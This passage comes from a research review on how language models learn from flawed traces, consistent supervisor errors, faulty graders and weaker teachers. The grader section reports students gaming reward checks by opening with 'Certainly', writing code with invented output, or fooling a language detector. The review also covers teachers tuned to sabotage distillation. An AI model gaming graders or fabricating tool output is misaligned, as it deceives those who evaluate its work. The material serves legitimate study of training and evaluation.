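Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others, because swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from about 1 percent to 98 percent. But training on paths alone did the same, so the swapped traces added nothing. The right traces beat the swapped ones on all five types of maze, by 23 points on depth-first mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues add that the model may have seen mazes in pretraining and needed to learn only the answer format. Either way, the advantage of irrelevant traces disappeared with a student that already knew the basics.

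Skipping pretraining isn't enough to produce that advantage either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the maze paper, trained student models with 124 million parameters from scratch on artificial school word problems. The arithmetic starts again from 0 after 22, so each answer is a number from 0 to 22. A student that always wrote 0 would be right about 15 percent of the time. The students trained on problems with up to 15 operations, some with traces from other problems and others with traces whose first sentences had their tokens shuffled.

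| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% jumbled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |

Here the swapped traces were slightly worse than no trace. The swapped student's 82 percent average looks high only because many of the problems were short. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 30 percent of those with eleven and 20 percent of those with fifteen. Giving it traces from other problems with the same number of operations didn't help. The student could do a few operations in one go, but the trace didn't help it with the rest.

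The results for jumbled traces fit the same account. On problems with fifteen operations, jumbling the first 10 percent of sentences affects one or two steps, which the student can apparently do silently, and it did not reduce accuracy. Jumbling 30 percent affects about five steps and reduced accuracy by 24 points. The jumbled part is also in the same place in every trace, like the single cut Hwang and colleagues made, so the student can predict where it will occur.

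The form of the answer may explain why swapped traces worked for mazes and not for word problems. A maze path is a long answer that the student writes one cell at a time, and each cell limits what can follow. The path is itself a worked solution, so a student can ignore the trace and still proceed step by step. The word problems end in a single number, so a student that ignores the trace can't work through the steps in its answer. The texts used by Li and colleagues are in between, because each ends in a written solution. A student that ignored the broken thoughts could still solve the problem in that solution, but only as briefly as the solutions it had trained on.

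The kind of damage also differs. A swapped maze trace keeps its internal order, and most of its lines follow from the lines just before them, even if they describe a different maze. The inserted steps each come from a different problem, so a step about counting combinations can land in the middle of a geometry proof. This breaks the links between steps as well as the link to the question.

Pretrained reasoning models do seem to use what their traces contain. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. It reports that replacing a model's trace with traces of similar length that the model had written for other problems lowered the probability of its original answer, on average, in every model tested. So the length of the trace isn't the only thing that matters. The drop doesn't measure how much the right trace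 contributes, because a trace about another problem can also push the model towards that problem's answer.

### What "structure" covers

The word covers at least three properties, and the main experiments change them in different combinations. The table sorts Li and colleagues' training texts by whether they are long, whether their steps are in order, and whether they concern the right problem.

| Training text | Long | In order | Right problem | Average score |
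|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact traces | yes | yes | yes | 66.3 |
| Wrong-answer traces | yes | yes | yes | 63.1 |
| Shuffled steps | yes | no | yes | 56.1 |
| Steps from other problems | yes | no | no | 44.5 |
| Final solution only | no | yes | yes | 49.5 |
| Short solutions from the collection | no | yes | yes | 43.8 |

Relevant traces weren't enough when they were short or their steps were out of order. The table has no row for long traces from other problems with their steps in the original order, the condition in which the maze students did so well. Without that row, we can't tell how much of the damage from inserted steps comes from irrelevance and how much from incoherence.

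For a capable student learning to write long solutions, "structure matters more than correctness" means that the student can learn from traces with many wrong numbers and wrong final answers, but not from traces whose steps mostly don't follow from what comes before. The traces can be incomplete, since students did fine without the middle. Correctness still matters, because random digits throughout destroyed the student's ability and the invented formulas in the lemonade trace did harm even though the trace looked orderly.

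## Errors the supervisor makes consistently

A consistent error is a mistake the supervisor makes in the same way whenever the same situation arises, so the wrong traces agree with each other. If the supervisor makes the mistake more than half the time, it is the most likely continuation in the training data, and a student that learns the data well will make it too. By contrast, a small student learned to add from traces with 70 percent of the digits corrupted, because the wrong digits disagreed with each other and the right one stayed the most common.

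### A supervisor who never changes the sign

To solve x + 5 = 12, a pupil can move the 5 to the other side and change its sign, which gives x = 12 − 5 = 7. Suppose one supervisor often moves the term without changing the sign and writes x = 12 + 5 = 17. Another supervisor makes errors just as often, but a different one each time. The table gives the counts of what each supervisor writes after "x = 12" in 100 such equations.

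| Continuation | Careless supervisor | Sign-dropping supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| − 5 (correct) | 40 | 40 |
| + 5 | 12 | 60 |
| − 4 | 12 | 0 |
| − 6 | 12 | 0 |
| × 5 | 12 | 0 |
| ÷ 5 | 12 | 0 |

Both supervisors solve 40 percent of the equations. But suppose a student learned how often its supervisor wrote each continuation, and then always wrote the most common one. It would solve every equation after learning from the careless supervisor and none after learning from the sign-dropping one. More traces would help the first student but only reinforce the second student's sign error.

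A student that already knows algebra takes some time to adopt the supervisor's error, because training moves its probabilities only gradually towards the frequencies in the data. Suppose the student starts at 0.95 for "− 5" and 0.05 for "+ 5", and the sign-dropping supervisor's traces pull these towards 0.40 and 0.60. The wrong sign becomes more likely once both probabilities pass 0.50, when the student has moved 45 of the 55 percentage points. If training stopped before then, the right sign would still be more likely. If the supervisor dropped the sign in every equation, the student would reach 0.50 less than halfway through the change.

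Some common checks miss this kind of error. An arithmetic checker accepts the line 12 + 5 = 17 because it is true. A majority vote among the supervisor's attempts doesn't help, because a supervisor that nearly always fails to change the sign will get 17 in most attempts. Comparing answers with a reference catches the error, but if the supervisor never changes the sign, this check removes almost every equation with a moved term, and the student gets almost no practice with them.

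### Misconceptions written as programs

Education researchers call a coherent but wrong procedure a malrule. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turned 101 malrules from 67 published sources into programs, including the sign-dropping rule. For each malrule, one program generates problems, another solves them correctly and a third solves them using the malrule. For 4x + 9 − 7 = 34, the malrule program writes 4x = 34 + 9 − 7 = 36 and gets x = 9 instead of 8. It makes the same error in a word problem about a phone plan that costs 29 dollars a month plus 5 dollars per gigabyte. For a bill of 114 dollars, it computes 5x = 114 + 29 and gets 28 gigabytes instead of 17.

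The problem generator picks numbers that expose the misconception. For a borrowing error in subtraction, for example, it picks digits that require borrowing. The library has 498 problem templates and can produce more than a million problems, each with a correct and a wrong trace.

Asking a model to invent mistakes is less reliable. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 word problems with wrong answers and asked for the work of a seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake. Another model scored the 26,584 resulting traces and gave 23.8 percent the lowest score, which was mainly for forced errors. One such trace correctly finds that Julia's package holds 10 spoons, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to reach the required 4, so a student can't learn a general rule from it.

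The library defines exactly what a consistent error is, but it provides no evidence that students learn one, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a student on their wrong traces.

### Random and consistent errors at equal frequency

Krestnikov (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one training set and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. The table gives the share of 500 test problems that each model solved when it always chose the most probable next token.

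| Student's parameters | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 31.1 | 20.8 |
| 12 million | 46.7 | 31.7 |
| 26 million | 50.5 | 36.1 |
| 86 million | 52.8 | 35.5 |

Students of every size did better with random errors, although half of the solutions were wrong in both sets. Does the student also prefer correct solutions, or do the random errors just split the vote? Krestnikov measured this by listing every wrong solution that his error generator could produce for a problem and computing

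$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A student that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50 percent, however many forms the errors take. When the training errors were random, the largest of these students scored 59.0 percent, so it slightly preferred correct solutions. When the errors followed the single false rule, it scored 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent on the problems where both solutions have the same length, so it showed no preference for correct solutions. The smaller students scored below 50 percent even with random errors, partly because they spread probability over solutions that never occurred in training.

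Dividing the errors among several false rules matters more than this preference. In another experiment with the smallest student, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with several, choosing one at random for each problem. The student favored the correct solution over a sampled wrong one in 47 percent of comparisons with one rule, 79 percent with two, and 90 percent with ten. The total share of probability on correct solutions didn't rise (47.9, 47.8 and 38.7 percent, respectively). The student was no better at telling true from false, but each false solution now received less probability.

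When the errors all follow one false rule, the student tends to favor whichever rule, true or false, is more common in its training data. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the student favored the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons. When 80 percent did, it favored the false solution in 90 percent. Ordinary text gave a similar result. Krestnikov replaced names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed scheme, such as always changing France to Japan. Students then favored the true paragraph over the altered one in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

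All of these students started with no knowledge. Pretraining includes far more correct algebra than any fine-tuning set, so a pretrained model wouldn't start at 50 percent even if its fine-tuning data had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

### Copying a habit of needless computation

A consistent flaw can be an unnecessary step as well as a false one. Puduppully and colleagues also trained students on their artificial word problems with valid but padded traces, which compute every quantity in the problem, including those the question doesn't need. The table shows what students wrote for problems with 15 operations.

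| Training traces | Traces without needless steps | Needless quantities per trace |
|---|---|---|
| All minimal | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| 90% padded, 10% minimal | 73.9% | 1.20 |
| All padded | 40.2% | 2.45 |

The 40.2 percent figure understates how consistently the student padded, because 37.8 percent of the test problems need every quantity and so leave nothing to pad. On the other problems, the student trained only on padded traces wrote a minimal trace about 4 percent of the time. On average, it computed 2.45 of the 2.66 needless quantities in the problems.

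By the same calculation, students trained on the mixture with 10 percent minimal traces wrote minimal traces for about 58 percent of the problems that allowed padding. A student that copied the majority pattern would have padded nearly all of them. The students probably padded less because the padding varies. The padded traces compute quantities in a random order, except that each must follow those it depends on, so a needless quantity can appear at many points, while the needed quantities appear in every trace. The student always writes its most probable continuation, which will often be a needed quantity, and each needed step makes the trace look more like a minimal one. The paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, 10 percent clean examples would help much less against an error that always takes the same form, such as the dropped sign.

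A student can also learn a bad habit from questions that always take the same form. In the standard training problems, the question always asks for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. Puduppully and colleagues took a student trained only on minimal traces and asked it for an earlier quantity instead. On problems with 20 operations, the share of its correct answers with padded traces rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and on problems with more irrelevant sentences it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. Between 89 and 97 percent of the needless quantities were steps towards the usual final one. The student had partly learned to compute towards the end of the chain, because in training the answer was always there.

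### Learning not to correct a mistake

Ikram and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to complete flawed solutions. They used 2,220 examples from MathDial, a data set of tutoring dialogues in which GPT-3.5 plays the pupil. Each example contained a problem and the pupil's solution without its last one or two lines, and the model was trained to finish the solution as the pupil had. On 587 test examples, it reached the pupil's wrong answer 70.2 percent of the time and the correct answer 4.6 percent of the time.

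This is a high rate of copying, but it doesn't show that the model absorbed the pupils' misconceptions. The model was usually given the flawed steps and only had to carry them through. The pupils also made many different mistakes, but in every training example the continuation left the work uncorrected. The model could learn not to correct the work without learning any particular mistake. Testing the model on new problems with no pupil's work to continue would show whether its own reasoning had changed.

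The researchers don't report a score for the same model before fine-tuning, and a model of this size may miss many mistakes even without it. The nearest comparison is Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model they prompted without fine-tuning. Although told to preserve every mistake, it reached the correct answer in 31.7 percent of cases and the pupil's answer in 42.2 percent. Fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the difference between the two models, though they are unrelated.

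### When the grader is consistently wrong

The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning, where the supervisor is a program or model that accepts or rejects the student's answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a grading error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the response, such as its format or a keyword. The student can learn to trigger only systematic errors.

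Suppose the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, at random. The expected reward is then 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct answer and ρ⁺ for a wrong one. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If both error rates are 20 percent, *J* is 0.6. Correct answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so training moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

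Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of decimal numbers, which let them compare a deliberately faulty grader with a perfect one. Their two students started at about 20 percent correct and reached about 90 percent with the perfect grader. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off lower than with the perfect grader, because the students learned to begin with that word and were then rewarded whatever they answered. When the grader accepted any answer containing "python", the students learned to write code and invent its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

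The grader's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. One grader accepted wrong answers close to the correct one on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but its students did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. Errors on both sides may roughly cancel out, while errors on one side push the student in that direction.

Consistent rejection of correct answers did less harm. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one student learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated English words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. A wrongly rejected answer earns the student nothing, so it has a reason to try another form of answer, but it has no reason to drop an error that earns a reward.

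A little correct supervision helped here too, though less when the bad habit interfered with the task. Using the perfect grader once every 10 steps mostly repaired the runs that had stopped improving, but for the "python" type of collapse, Egashira and colleagues had to use it every second step. In most of these runs, the students kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

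### Overconfidence and damage outside the training domain

A teacher's general tendencies might also pass to a student. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, tuned teachers so that students would learn badly from them. The tuning rewarded a teacher for correct answers and for text to which a small reference model assigned low probability. The teachers kept their scores, but students trained to match the teachers' next-token probabilities did much worse. Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 41.3 to 16.5 percent on hard mathematics problems and from 68.9 to 27.6 percent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

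The researchers then read the students' answers to questions the students had solved before. On knowledge questions, they often found fluent but false claims. They suggest that the teachers had learned to guess confidently from their own reinforcement learning and passed this on to the students. As evidence, they cite a large gap between how often a student solves a question at least once in 16 attempts and how often its most common answer is right. But the untrained students had a gap of about the same size, and on three knowledge tests it grew by a point at most or shrank after training. The researchers report no direct measure of confidence, so the transfer of overconfidence remains a hypothesis.

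The students clearly didn't copy another of their failures from the teachers. In reasoning tasks, they often reached the right answer, started rechecking it and changed to a wrong one. Given the same text up to that point, the teachers kept the right answer 89 to 95 percent of the time.

The evidence of consistent errors is better for ordinary teachers. Zhan and colleagues compared how a teacher scored a student's correct and wrong attempts at the same question. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-8B favored the wrong attempt for 60 percent of the questions and the larger Qwen3-32B for 66 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random scoring. On mathematics, both favored the wrong attempt less than 40 percent of the time. Learning from these scores would push a student towards wrong answers on SuperGPQA and correct ones in mathematics.

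To see whether a narrow flaw in training can spread to other subjects, Zhan and colleagues tuned some teachers on mathematics alone and tested the students on knowledge questions.

| Student | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 68.9 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 34.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | CommonsenseQA | 74.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 29.7 | 2.6 |

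The damage spread, but probably not because the students learned false beliefs. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so guessing would score about 20 percent. Scores far below that suggest the students often gave no usable answer, and the paper describes students that repeated phrases and lost the required answer format. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The teachers here weren't tuned to give wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a student that learns wrong algebra from its supervisor becomes less truthful about medicine.

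### Do stronger students resist consistent errors?

In Krestnikov's experiments, larger students didn't resist consistent errors any better than smaller ones. He repeated the comparison with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, again trained from scratch. The table gives the share of probability on correct solutions, where 50 percent means no preference. In the last column, the wrong answer used one of ten offsets, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which one.

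| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Error set by a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8 | 50.2 | 44.7 |
| 474 million | 54.9 | 49.9 | 43.4 |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5 | 50.7 | 43.1 |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6 | 49.3 | 43.7 |

No column shows a trend with size. In the last column, the students may have moved towards the predictable error or simply become less sure of the correct answer, and the measurements can't distinguish between the two.

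One exception was a false rule that added a constant to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The smallest student, with 3.5 million parameters, assigned 62.6 percent of the probability to correct solutions, while the student with 86 million parameters assigned them 55.6 percent. The larger student therefore resisted this error less, and Krestnikov has no explanation for why either resisted it.

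Experiments with capable pretrained models give mixed evidence, and they only prompted the models. When Ikram and colleagues instructed models to preserve a pupil's mistake, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected it in 70.4 percent of cases, compared with 34.4 percent for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, which looks like resistance. But stronger models were also better at working out a misconception from one example. Chen and colleagues showed models a single wrong answer from a pupil and asked what the same pupil would answer to a differently worded problem. Models with 70 billion parameters or more predicted the pupil's answer correctly 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.1 percent for smaller models.

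A strong student initially gives a dropped sign a low probability, so fine-tuning may have to change it more before it makes the error. But it may also recognize the rule behind the error after fewer examples and apply it more widely.

These experiments leave the question open for pretrained students trained on a consistent error. The malrule library would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could train several sizes of one model family on equations in which the supervisor drops the sign 20, 60 or 100 percent of the time, and count how often each student drops it on new equations and in word problems during training. Comparing these results with the untrained students' error rates would show how much of the error the students had learned, and training students on a matched set with random slips would show how much of the damage came from the error's consistency.

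## Strong students trained on a weaker model's traces

Most teachers in the experiments above were better at the task than their students. When the teacher is worse, the outcome depends on how much worse it is. Students improved after training on traces from smaller teachers of about their own ability, even traces that reached wrong answers. But one student became worse at mathematics after training on everything a far worse teacher wrote.

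### What strong students copied from weak labels

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, how far the students outperformed their supervisors depended on the task. In text classification, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. When predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

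The students still copied some mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor on more test questions than the supervisor got right. For example, if a supervisor answers 70 percent of questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, the student must share at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models from limited data.

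Copying also increased during training. In the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student hadn't yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning how the supervisor tends to err rather than memorizing individual labels. On the classification tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points. Finding that peak requires true labels, though, and choosing when to stop with the weak labels gained only about a third as much.

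To see which errors students copy, the researchers built supervisors whose errors were either easy or impossible to predict. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each science question, a long list of numbers. The supervisor used only the start of the list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

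They then added random flips to the labels of a predictable supervisor. The student ended up close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had discarded the random errors and kept the systematic ones. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to the end of each question, so that copying it took no skill. Students recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with around 20 percent on the original tasks.

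### Plain fine-tuning on weak solutions

A worked solution gives the student more to learn from than a label does, but it can also contain more errors to copy. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-70b on solutions written by three much smaller models. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K word problems. The last column shows the results when they kept only solutions with correct answers.

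| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student, all solutions | Student, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2 | 29.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8 | 42.4 | 54.2 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5 | 61.3 | 67.6 |

The student beat all three teachers, but by at most nine points. The share of the gap that the paper reports implies a ceiling of about 72 percent with human-written solutions.

The student could already do far better than the table suggests. With four randomly chosen Gemma-2b solutions in its prompt and no training, it scored 56.5 percent. After training on all 7,000 of Gemma-2b's solutions, it scored 27 points lower, only four points above the teacher. The four solutions were no more reliable than the 7,000, but they were enough to show the student what to do. Fine-tuning on the whole set also taught it to solve problems about as badly as Gemma-2b.

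On the harder problems of MATH, the student trained on all of Gemma-2b's solutions scored 10.0 percent, below the teacher's 11.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning isn't adequate for difficult reasoning. But the gap is only eight questions out of 500, and the student did improve slightly on the 7.2 percent it scored before training, when told to think step by step. The effect of filtering the data is clearer. Trained on only the 644 solutions with correct answers, the student scored 15.6 percent, so including the other 5,356 made it miss 28 more questions.

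Results were similar for a newer pair of models. Llama3-8b-instruct scored 11.8 percent on OlympicArena, a collection of very hard questions, and Llama3-70b scored 12.5 percent after training on the smaller model's solutions. That is a difference of two questions out of 313.

### Three students and their smaller teachers

Yuan and colleagues used longer traces and newer models. Their students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). The teachers came from the same family, had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and had learned to write longer solutions through reinforcement learning. Each teacher wrote one solution to every question in the three hardest levels of the MATH training set.

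The researchers fine-tuned each student on all of a teacher's traces and, separately, on only those with correct answers. For one teacher per student, they also fine-tuned it on only the traces with wrong answers. The main text gives the number of passes through the data as five, and the appendix gives it as ten. The researchers averaged each student's scores on five tests: MATH, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, GPQA-Diamond and Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics questions).

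| Student | Teacher | Before | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only | Retained gain | Retained gain without AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 | 65% | 81% |
| 14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 83% | 88% |
| 32B | 14B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 81% | 94% |

Students trained only on wrong-answer traces gained between two thirds and five sixths as much as those trained on correct ones. The last column leaves out AMC, which has only 40 questions but counts as much as any other test in the average. The 7B student got eight fewer AMC questions right with wrong traces than with correct ones, which accounts for four of the seven points between its two averages.

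Yuan and colleagues write that the 7B student did better when trained on wrong-answer traces than on the unfiltered set, but their table shows it scoring 43.8 with the wrong-answer traces and 45.6 with the unfiltered set. The 14B student did score higher with the wrong-answer traces, by a quarter of a point.

On MATH, which has 500 questions, the 7B, 14B and 32B students retained 53, 86 and 97 percent of the gain. The larger students also had better teachers, so this trend may not mean that larger students make better use of wrong traces. A teacher that fails only on the hardest questions probably writes better wrong traces than one that fails on two questions in five.

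Some of the gain probably comes from learning to give an answer in the right format, which traces with wrong answers show as well as traces with correct ones. Before training, the 7B student scored 14 percent on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. After training on wrong-answer traces, it scored 36 percent, slightly more than after training on correct-answer traces.

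### Smaller teachers that were not weaker

The teachers in that table had fewer parameters than their students but did no worse on the tests. Reinforcement learning had raised the 7B teacher's average to 50.5, 15 points above the untrained 14B student. The 14B teacher was 16 points above the untrained 32B student, and the 1.5B teacher was level with the untrained 7B student. These runs therefore show that students can learn from the failures of an equal or better teacher, as the earlier experiments with wrong-answer traces had already shown.

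The experiment included four other pairs, for seven in total. In three of the seven, the teacher's average was below the student's. Yuan and colleagues didn't run the wrong-answer condition for those three, but they compared unfiltered traces with correct ones for all seven.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student before | All traces | Correct only | Cost of not filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
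| 7B | 0.5B | 21.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 41.7 | 9.9 |
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 5.2 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 4.4 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 3.3 |
| 32B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 38.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 5.5 |
| 32B | 7B | 50.5 | 38.9 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 2.0 |
| 32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 1.1 |

Because each teacher wrote one trace per question, the unfiltered set contains every trace in the correct-only set, plus the wrong ones. A student that discarded all the errors should therefore do at least as well when trained on the unfiltered set. In all seven pairs, the student trained on it did worse on average. The one- or two-point differences in the last two rows could be chance. The paper lists two sets of scores for the 14B student trained on all of the 7B teacher's traces, and they differ by one question on AMC and six on MATH. But the correct-only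 set is unlikely to come out ahead in all seven pairs by chance.

Larger students were no better at discarding errors. With the 1.5B teacher, the 7B, 14B and 32B students scored 5.2, 4.4 and 5.5 points lower when trained on unfiltered traces than on filtered ones. The 14B and 32B students also had identical MATH scores with this teacher, 70.2 when trained on all its traces and 76.0 when trained on only the correct ones. The gap was smaller with a better teacher, which writes fewer wrong traces. By contrast, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer errors, although their models spanned a far wider range of sizes.

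The paper's headline figure, that weak teachers recover close to 94 percent of the gains from reinforcement learning, also depends on filtering. It comes from testing the 7B student on MATH after training it on only the 1.5B teacher's correct traces. With all of the teacher's traces, the figure is 58 percent. Filtering, like reinforcement learning, requires the right answer to every training question, so a supervisor who can't check the answers has only the unfiltered traces to train on.

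### When the student ended up worse

The worst result came from the 0.5B teacher, whose unfiltered traces lowered the 7B student's MATH score from 60 to 52. The table gives the results on all five tests.

| Test | Teacher | Student before | All traces | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 9.8 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Minerva | 9.9 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 36.4 |
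| AMC 2023 | 22.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 31.8 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

The student answered 41 fewer questions correctly on MATH and 63 fewer on OlympiadBench, far more than sampling could explain. Its average across all five tests still rose by a point because it gained on Minerva and GPQA-Diamond, where its scores before training were very low.

The correct-only column is the best evidence that the wrong traces lowered the student's score. Both sets came from the same teacher and have much the same style, but the correct traces raised the student's MATH score by nine points, while the full set lowered it by eight. If the teacher did about as well on the training questions as on the test, roughly two thirds of the full set was wrong. The traces may have had other faults too, since small models that always write their most probable token sometimes repeat themselves until they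 reach the length limit. Yuan and colleagues don't describe what these traces looked like.

Yang and colleagues' run with Gemma-2b is the nearest parallel. In both experiments the student could already do about twice as well as the teacher, taking Llama2-70b's 56.5 percent with four examples as its ability, and it fell towards the teacher's level after training on everything the teacher wrote. The drop was much larger in the Gemma-2b run. The experiments differ in model, trace length and training settings, and any of these could explain the larger drop.

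### Teachers trained to reason

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to reason step by step matters more than its size or accuracy. They compared teachers trained with reinforcement learning to ordinary versions of the same models. The 7B student scored 71.2 on MATH after learning from the 1.5B teacher trained with reinforcement learning, and 67.2 after learning from the ordinary 32B model. On AMC, the student scored 40.0 before training, 40.0 after learning from the large teacher, and 52.5 after learning from the small one. Students gained little from a larger ordinary teacher.

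The experiment shows that a small teacher can be as useful as a model 21 times its size, but not that the accuracy of its traces is unimportant. The ordinary 32B model beat the small teacher on AMC, 42.5 to 27.5, but the training questions came from MATH, where the two were almost equal, at 60.4 and 59.0. The small teacher had also learned from MATH problems with checked answers during its reinforcement learning, so it may have been more accurate on the training questions than on the test. The 17-point gap between all and correct-only traces from the 0.5B teacher suggests that accuracy matters a great deal.

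The students clearly did pick up the teachers' way of writing. On AMC problems, the 7B, 14B and 32B students wrote an average of 883, 644 and 600 tokens before training on the 1.5B teacher's traces, and 1,546, 1,559 and 1,374 after.

### A corrected slip and a new mistake

One printed example is meant to show a student correcting its teacher's work. The task is to find the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, where each set is contained in the next and uses only numbers from 1 to 10.

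In a sequence of *n* sets, each number either enters at one of the *n* positions or never appears, so it has *n* + 1 possibilities. With ten numbers, there are (*n* + 1)¹⁰ sequences of length *n*, and the total is

$$K = 2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$$

The weak teacher got this far but then wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, so its last digits added up to 40 instead of 45, and it answered 0 instead of 5. The untrained student had a poor plan. It gave each number three possibilities regardless of the sequence's length, wrote a short program and made up the program's output.

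The trained student followed the teacher's plan, gave 5¹⁰ the right last digit and answered 5. Yuan and colleagues describe this as keeping the teacher's structure while correcting its computational errors. But the student also assumed that every sequence starts with the empty set, which the problem doesn't require, although its example happens to start that way. This gave *n* possibilities for each number instead of *n* + 1, and a different total:

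$$1^{10} + 2^{10} + \dots + 10^{10}$$

The two sums differ only in that one includes 11¹⁰ and the other 1¹⁰. Both powers end in 1, so the sums end in the same digit. The student fixed the slip but made an error of method that the teacher hadn't, and reached the right answer by luck, as in the version of Maya's problem where dividing 15 by 5 happens to give 3.

### Filtering or elicitation

A student that outperforms its teacher may have learned the correct steps in the traces and not the wrong ones, or the traces may only have elicited an ability it already had. Yuan and colleagues claim that their method lets a student acquire new knowledge, while reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already do. They don't test this claim, because either explanation could account for a higher score on one attempt per question.

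Elicitation can bring out only what the student already knows, so it doesn't help when the supervisor has something new to teach. Filtering would work in that case, but only if the student can recognize errors in material it is still learning.

The cleanest test would use something the student can't already know, such as an invented mathematical operation. Researchers could teach the operation to a weak model, have it write traces with occasional mistakes, and train a strong model on them. If the strong model learned the operation and applied it more accurately than its teacher, it would have filtered out errors. If it improved only on familiar mathematics, the traces would only have elicited what it already knew. The small student that learned addition from traces with corrupted digits did filter out errors in this sense, although a program generated its traces and the errors were random.

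With ordinary problems, researchers can put a few of the weak traces in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. If prompting does as well as fine-tuning, elicitation is enough to explain the gain. In the Gemma-2b experiment, prompting did nearly twice as well. Researchers could also count how often the student gives the teacher's particular wrong answers, before training and at several points during it. If the student filters out errors, that rate should not rise. If the traces merely elicit ability the student already has, it may improve quickly and then start to copy the errors, as the students of Burns and colleagues did. Yuan and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, but not how often student and teacher made the same mistakes.

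### Failed attempts by weaker agents

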